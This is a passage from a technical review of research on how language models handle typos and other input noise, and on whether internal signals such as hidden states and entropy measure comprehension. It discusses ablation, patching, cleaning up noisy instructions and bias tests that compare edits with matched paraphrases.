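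The drop in accuracy on clean inputs is slightly inflated, because accuracy that starts at 100% can only fall. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by one to nine points. But random neurons are a lenient comparison, because the score is higher for neurons that respond strongly, and switching off a very active neuron changes a model more than switching off a nearly inactive one. Comparing typo neurons with equally active ones would show more clearly whether the typo neurons have a special role.

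A neuron that responds strongly to a typo may be repairing it or may be disrupted by it, and Tsuji and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish the two. To look for a difference, they compared 100 definitions that Gemma models still answered correctly after a typo with 100 that the models got wrong. When the models answered correctly, more of the typo neurons were between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. Repair may happen there, but the typos that did no harm may also have been easier. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

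### Typo heads

Tsuji and colleagues looked for typo heads among the attention heads in a similar way. At each position, they scored how unevenly a head spread its attention over the tokens, from 0 for equal weights to 1 for all the weight on one token. They then applied the same subtraction as for neurons. The most extreme scores were negative, and they conclude that typo heads repair words by attending widely to the context.

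The subtraction doesn't work as well for negative scores. Suppose a head scores 0.6 on clean text, 0.5 on split words and 0.5 on typos. Splitting alone explains the whole change, but the formula subtracts the larger of the clean and split scores from the typo score and gives −0.1, as if the wrong letter had widened the head's attention. Subtracting the smaller one would give zero. The negative scores may therefore partly reflect tokenization, which the split version was supposed to rule out.

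Ablation gave little evidence that these heads matter especially for typos. In Gemma 2 27B, switching off 22 typo heads lowered clean accuracy to 69%, but switching off 22 random heads lowered it to 35%. Qwen 2.5 3B showed the opposite pattern: clean accuracy fell to 46% without the typo heads and only to 97% without random heads. In the Llama models, both kinds of ablation lowered clean accuracy to 18% or less. Models have far fewer heads than neurons, so the comparison can depend on whether the random set includes a single essential head.

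### Do models use the context?

Tsuji and colleagues conclude that neurons in the middle layers use wide context to do the core of the repair. This seems to conflict with *Word Form Matters*, where removing the surrounding words hardly affected how well the hidden state of a scrambled word recovered.

The typo-neuron study didn't vary the context. Its conclusion that typo neurons in the early middle layers use context relies on earlier research, which found that models combine information from the whole text in those layers. This makes the conclusion plausible, but neurons there could also do something else. The ablation results don't settle the question, because the researchers switched off typo neurons at all depths together.

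*Word Form Matters* varied the context, and its result stayed stable when the researchers hid different words. But they studied only long words and measured similarity at the damaged word, whereas Tsuji and colleagues measured whether the model eventually produced the right answer.

Both findings could be true, since short or ambiguous words may need context that long ones don't. The evidence that long scrambled words need little context is stronger than the evidence that middle-layer neurons use context. Researchers could combine the two designs by switching off only the middle-layer typo neurons, once with the surrounding words and once without them. If the neurons work by using context, switching them off should do much less additional harm when there is none.

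### Copying clean values into a noisy run

Chan and colleagues used activation patching on the smallest GPT-2, with the same Wikipedia passages as in their measurements of CKA. They took the output of one attention head from the clean run, put it in place of the same head's output in the noisy run, and measured how far the model's behaviour recovered:

recovery = 100 × (O_patched − O_noisy) / (O_clean − O_noisy)

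Here O is either the loss or the output divergence. Recovery is 0% if the patch changes nothing and 100% if it fully restores the clean result. If the loss is 3.92 on the clean passage and 8.57 on the noisy one, a patch that lowers the noisy loss to 8.10 has a recovery of about 10%.

The researchers compared each head's recovery with what the head normally does. Recovery correlated most strongly with copying, which means raising the probability of the tokens a head attends to. To measure copying, they passed the vectors of 5,000 vocabulary tokens through each head and counted how often the same token was among the top five outputs. The table shows the correlations with recovery at 30% noise.

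| What the head does | Loss, random tokens | Loss, shuffling | Divergence, random tokens | Divergence, shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies tokens | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Continues repeated phrases (induction) | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Attends to the previous token | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.22 | −0.04 |

Induction heads show that a large internal change doesn't have to matter much. Noise tended to spread their attention more than that of other heads, but restoring their clean outputs helped no more than restoring those of other heads. Copying heads were only weakly linked to changes in attention but strongly linked to recovery.

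It makes sense that copying heads matter when noise replaces tokens, because their clean outputs can restore words missing from the noisy passage. But some heads may influence the output more than others regardless of what they do. Chan and colleagues partly accounted for this by adjusting for each head's layer and weight size. The link with copying remained, but they conclude that it doesn't establish copying as the cause. The correlations are also based on how the heads rank and don't measure how much any head recovered, so a correlation of 0.74 is possible even if the best head restores only 1% of the loss.

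The experiment covered only random token replacement and shuffling because patching, like CKA, needs the tokens of the two runs to line up. The passages also contain no questions. A test of comprehension would patch the damaged word in a question that the model answers correctly when clean and incorrectly when noisy. As a control, it could patch in the hidden state of a different word, such as "Austria" instead of "Australia", and check whether the answer changes to match that word.

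### Clean text or clean hidden states?

If noise causes errors by moving hidden states, training a model to move them back should help. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with having the model clean up the text first. They tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, an older Google model, on three classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. They added noise only to the instruction, searching for the edits that lowered accuracy most, using either character edits ("clahsify") or word replacements ("emotion" for "sentiment").

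For the first approach, representation alignment, they trained small additions to the model on 2,900 pairs of texts. The training reduced the cosine distance between the clean and noisy hidden states at the middle layer. For the second, they gave the model a few examples and asked it to restore the instruction, either once or up to five times in a row. They also tested a version they had trained on the same pairs.

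The table shows the drop in accuracy that the noise caused, as a percentage of the accuracy with the clean instruction. The last column shows the average reduction in that drop.

| Method | Drop, word replacements | Drop, character edits | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 7.7 | – |
| Representation alignment | 11.3 | 5.3 | 33.8 |
| Clean-up, once | 13.0 | 1.6 | 41.7 |
| Clean-up, repeated | 12.5 | 1.5 | 44.3 |
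| Clean-up, repeated, with training | 7.2 | 3.0 | 59.2 |
| Choosing more predictable words | 18.2 | 11.0 | −16.3 |

Cleaning up the text worked better overall than alignment, even without training. Alignment beat untrained clean-up on word replacements, perhaps because a replacement such as "emotion" is correctly spelt and doesn't look like an error. But when both were trained on the same data, clean-up was better for both kinds of noise.

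The last row is from a method that replaced words to lower the instruction's average negative log-likelihood. It made the results worse, so making a noisy instruction more probable under a language model evidently doesn't restore its meaning.

The success of clean-up shows that the noisy instructions often still contained what the model needed, and that the model could recover more of this information in a separate step than it used when it attempted the task directly. Cleaning up these instructions was easier than repairing a noisy mathematics problem, where a damaged number may be impossible to recover.

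The weaker result for alignment suggests that hidden states can become more similar without regaining everything the model needs. But the training may not have brought the states close enough, and the experiment tried alignment at only one layer, whereas clean text gives the model the right input at every position from the first layer on. A fairer test of whether the hidden states cause the loss of accuracy would copy the clean states into the noisy run, one layer at a time, and measure how many must be replaced before accuracy recovers.

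## Two inferences from internal signals to understanding

Suppose a researcher adds typos to a question and finds that an internal signal, such as a hidden state or the token entropy, has hardly changed. It is tempting to argue:

1. The noise barely changed the signal.
2. The signal tracks what the question means.
3. So the model still understands the question.

If the signal has changed a lot, the tempting argument is the opposite:

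1. The noise changed the signal a lot.
2. A change that large means that the model has lost the meaning.
3. So the model no longer understands the question.

Each of the two arguments has two premises, a measurement and a bridging premise that connects the measured signal to the meaning of the question. Any of the four premises can be false.

### When the signal barely changes

Park and colleagues found that unrelated questions have an average cosine similarity above 0.95 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A similarity of 0.95 between a clean and a noisy question is therefore a bigger change than it looks.

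The bridging premise fails for entropy when a model confidently misreads "Austrlia" as Austria. It can also fail for hidden states. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compares reasoning problems written in Standard American English with the same problems in African American English. Switching dialect changes the wording but keeps the question, although a dialect isn't noise. At the last layer, the hidden states for the dialect versions were closer to the originals than those for translations or versions with character noise. Yet accuracy fell by 3.09 points for the dialect and by 0.04 to 1.23 points for the others. Predicting harm from similarity would therefore have identified the wrong edit as the most harmful, though the losses are small and the comparison is between kinds of edit rather than individual questions.

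The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because "still understands" implies that the model understood the clean question. A model that guesses from the multiple-choice options may show little change when the question has typos because it never used the question.

### When the signal changes a lot

A large change in the signal may come from how it is calculated. For example, CKA can fall when a typo splits a word in two, simply because the later words move to new positions.

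The bridging premise fails in the "Crance" example. The model still answered Paris, even though its final hidden state turned by more than the average angle between unrelated prompts. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) similarly reports that models that read images can keep the same predictions while their internal representations change substantially.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* reports that, in the four models whose hidden states it examines, typos moved those states in a characteristic direction whether the answer was right or wrong. A probe trained on three kinds of letter error could detect a fourth kind in new questions, with an average AUROC of 90.5 to 94.3 depending on the model. The researchers use this signal to decide when a model should reason step by step, but it shows only that the text contains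 typos, not that the model has misunderstood it.

Information can also become harder to detect at one position and still be available at another. David and colleagues trained a probe to detect malicious requests from the hidden state at the end of the message. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 97.4% of malicious requests when they were clean and 85.4% after about three small edits. When they added a short fixed text after the message and read the hidden state there, detection was within 0.6 percentage points of its original level.

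### Three conditions for the bridging premise

A signal would be a credible measure of comprehension if it met three conditions:

- It responds more to a change of meaning than to an equally large change of surface.
- It predicts which individual questions the model will get wrong after noise.
- Manipulating it changes the answer in the way that the meaning would predict.

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, provide evidence on the first condition. They took 1,400 sentences and gave each about 24 rewordings and 21 changes of meaning, such as a negation or a different quantity. For each change of meaning, they calculated a ratio:

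ratio = ‖AᵀΔ_m‖² / mean ‖AᵀΔ_w‖²

Here Δ_m is the shift in the hidden state after changing the sentence's meaning, and Δ_w is the shift after rewording it. Multiplying by Aᵀ keeps only the part of each shift that lies along 256 chosen directions. A ratio above 1 means changing the meaning had more effect than changing the wording.

With random directions, which roughly reflect overall distance, the average ratio was between 0.57 and 0.86 in the seven models, so rewording a sentence moved the hidden state further than changing its meaning did. Directions trained to respond to meaning and ignore wording had ratios of 1.05 to 2.05, and 0.96 to 1.76 when both the training and the test used different sentences. None of the rewordings involved typos. The main comparison also doesn't match the edits for size, and a wordy paraphrase changes much more text than a negation.

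*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compares changes in meaning with matched superficial edits. Changes in meaning had a larger effect on its measure of later layers, but ordinary rewordings also had strong effects, sometimes stronger than those of changes in meaning.

For the second condition, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, rewrote each of 500 multiple-choice questions in six ways. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the originals correctly, but got 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions wrong. They predicted these errors from three numbers: the model's margin for the correct option on the original question, the distance between the original and rewritten hidden states at layer 52 of 64, and how much this distance grew by layer 54. The AUROC was 95.3, compared with 86.9 for the margin alone. Question difficulty can't explain all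 of this, because when the model got one rewrite of a question wrong and another right, the distance grew more for the wrong one in 77.8% of pairs.

The score was less impressive on rewrites of a second test, where it reached 92.6 and the margin alone reached 95.6, though there were only 15 errors to predict. The score may also be weak evidence of whether a model understood the meaning. An AI screening of 504 rewrites from the first test rejected 283 because they might have changed the task, and the score predicted errors about equally well for the rejected and accepted rewrites. If a rewrite did change the question, a model that followed the new meaning would be marked wrong.

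A later experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that many of the errors weren't misreadings. They presented each rewritten question with the answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error, 28 did so in only one order and none in all four. A model that had misread the question would probably fail in more than one order.

Hu and colleagues also tested the third condition. They took 187 rewrites that Qwen had answered wrongly and moved the final hidden state at layer 54 towards its value for the original question. Moving it halfway corrected 51% of the errors, and replacing it completely corrected 81%. In a smaller test, equally large changes in random directions corrected only about 3%, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. But a hidden state this close to the output may already contain most of the decision, so the edit could correct the answer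 without restoring the model's understanding of the question.

Ahtesham and Zhong changed a sentence's meaning and then removed the corresponding part of the hidden state. This closed 7% to 29% of the gap between the model's predictions for the changed sentence and those for the original, depending on the model. Control edits closed almost none of it. Results like these are more informative than a drop in accuracy after switching off neurons, because switching off the supposed typo neurons also harmed performance on clean text.

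### Comparing an edit with harmless edits

Researchers who test models for bias also have to separate the effect of meaning from the effect of wording. They might change a patient's gender in a medical question and count how often the answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that this edit changes the wording too, and that models also respond to harmless rewording. On 919 diagnosis questions where gender should not matter, swapping it changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%.

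They therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. The size has to match because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one medical task, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. For each prompt i, the researchers calculate:

Δ_i = d(p_i, p_i′) − d(p_i, p_i″)

Here p_i is the original prompt, p_i′ the targeted edit and p_i″ the paraphrase. The function d measures how far apart the model's answer probabilities are for two prompts, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A statistical test then checks whether the average Δ_i is above zero. Comparing probabilities catches changes that counting answers misses, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. In simulations, comparing probabilities was much better than counting answers at detecting real effects.

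To check that the method can detect a strong effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

The table shows what happened when they applied the comparison to four existing datasets.

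| Dataset | What the edits change | Result with matched paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb | Gender and writing style in medical cases | 5 of 120 tests significant, all for colourful language in the smaller of two models |
| Q-Pain | Race and gender of patients in pain | 5 of 28 differences significant, but paraphrasing also had a significant effect in 4 of the 5 |
| DiscrimEval | Age, race and gender in decisions such as loan approvals | None of 14 contrasts significant |
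| Bias in Bios | Gender in biographies of professors and nurses | Significant; changing the gender to female cut the odds of "professor" by about 40% |

Many more effects would have seemed real if each edit had been compared only with the model's random variation. On MedPerturb, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model differed from repeated answers to the same prompt, but in 12 of those 14 the difference was indistinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing.

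A non-significant result doesn't prove there is no effect. MedPerturb has only 100 cases and DiscrimEval only 70 scenarios, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would hide a real effect. The DiscrimEval test used Llama models, whereas the original study used Claude 2.0. For the most extensive edits, most paraphrases changed fewer tokens than the edit they were meant to match. This makes the result for colourful language less certain, but it can't explain why other edits showed no effect.

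The method uses a model's output probabilities, but d could equally be the distance between hidden states. If d measures comprehension, Δ_i should be clearly positive when the targeted edit changes what the question asks.

### A two-by-two test

The answer to "Which planets have no moons?" is Mercury and Venus. A tester can change the question's text a little or a lot, and can keep or change its meaning in either case. For a small edit, replacing "no" with "zero" keeps the meaning, while replacing it with "two" changes the answer to Mars. The two large edits also differ from each other only in that word.

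The numbers in the table are invented. Distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity to the original question's hidden state at the end of the prompt. Entropy is the semantic entropy of the answers, which is 0.2 bits for the original question.

| Question | Surface change | Meaning | Distance, pattern A | Entropy, pattern A | Distance, pattern B | Entropy, pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which planets have zero moons? | Small | Kept | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
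| Which planets have two moons? | Small | Changed | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| List every planet with zero natural satellites. | Large | Kept | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| List every planet with two natural satellites. | Large | Changed | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 1.1 |

In pattern A, changing the meaning adds 0.26 to the distance on average, while making a large rather than a small surface change adds only 0.03. This would support using the distance as a measure of comprehension. In pattern B, changing the meaning adds 0.01 and the larger surface change adds 0.28, so the distance reflects only surface changes. Heavy misspelling would then look like a loss of meaning, and changing "no" to "two" would hardly affect the distance.

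The entropies need to be read differently, because all four questions are clear and a model that understands them should have low entropy on each. The rise in pattern B would show that entropy responds to unfamiliar wording. But the low values in pattern A wouldn't show that entropy measures comprehension, because a model that confidently misread "two" as "no" could also produce them. A better test would replace different words with a blank. Entropy should rise when "no" is missing, because several questions are then possible, but not when "have" is missing, because the question is still easy to recover.

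Pattern A could also have other causes. "No" and "zero" are related words, which may be enough to keep the hidden states close. The two questions about zero moons also share an answer, so the distance might track the answer rather than the question. The tester can check this with "Which planets are closer to the Sun than Earth?", a different question with the same answer, Mercury and Venus. If its distance from the original were only 0.05, the signal would mostly reflect the answer.

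A real test would need hundreds of questions, with changes in surface and meaning measured separately. *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates meaning-preserving edits, measures surface changes by counting changed characters and uses a language model to judge meaning. The tester should also write down the expected patterns in advance. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents its results in a similar way, showing the outcomes predicted by two hypotheses next to the actual outcomes.

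The other two conditions require further experiments. Among typo-filled versions of the same question, wrong answers should be more common at larger distances. Copying the relevant hidden states from the "two" question into a run on the "zero" question should change the answer to Mars.

### What internal measures could add

Defenders of internal measures can accept all this and reply that answers are also imperfect evidence of understanding. A model can give the right answer without using the question, or be confused in a way that hasn't yet changed its answer. An internal signal might reveal either problem before anyone relies on the answer.

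There is good evidence of hidden confusion. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) uses groups of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, with algebra software used to prove that the detail can't affect the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and also gives the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules for all four floor areas, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by almost two thirds between the smallest area and the largest.

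A group counted as sensitive if the probability of the correct answer fell by at least 39%. This happened in 50% of 140 groups for Qwen and 23% for Llama 3.1 8B. A probe on Qwen's hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted which groups were sensitive with an AUROC of 76.0, compared with 65.1 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. However, a classifier based on token entropy reached 72.7, and the difference between it and the probe could easily be due to chance, so the confusion was already detectable in the output probabilities before it appeared in the answer.

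Switching off four attention heads in Qwen removed the drop in probability on 20 strongly affected problem groups without reducing accuracy on 40 others. This is good evidence that those heads cause the sensitivity in Qwen, though the same method had no reliable effect in two other models. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of stable groups made only 37% of those groups sensitive, so the probe captures just part of the cause.

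Other comparisons give mixed results:

- *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether probes can identify the capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a classifier that only counted words by 12 to 23 points, so hidden states contain more than the surface of the text.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by about three points at most, compared with features of the prompt.
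- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that hidden states added little to a combination of output signals on one task, but continued to help on multiple-choice questions.
- Across questions, the hidden states in Kirin's study did not beat a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text.

The evidence is weaker for detecting correct answers that don't depend on the question. Mishra and colleagues showed that irrelevant details can affect a model that answers correctly, but such a model may still be using the relevant ones. A direct test would collect questions that a model answers correctly both with and without the question text, and questions that it answers correctly only with the text, then check whether an internal measure differs between the two groups. None of these studies did this. The test would also need to compare the measure with the simpler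 behavioural method of deleting the question.
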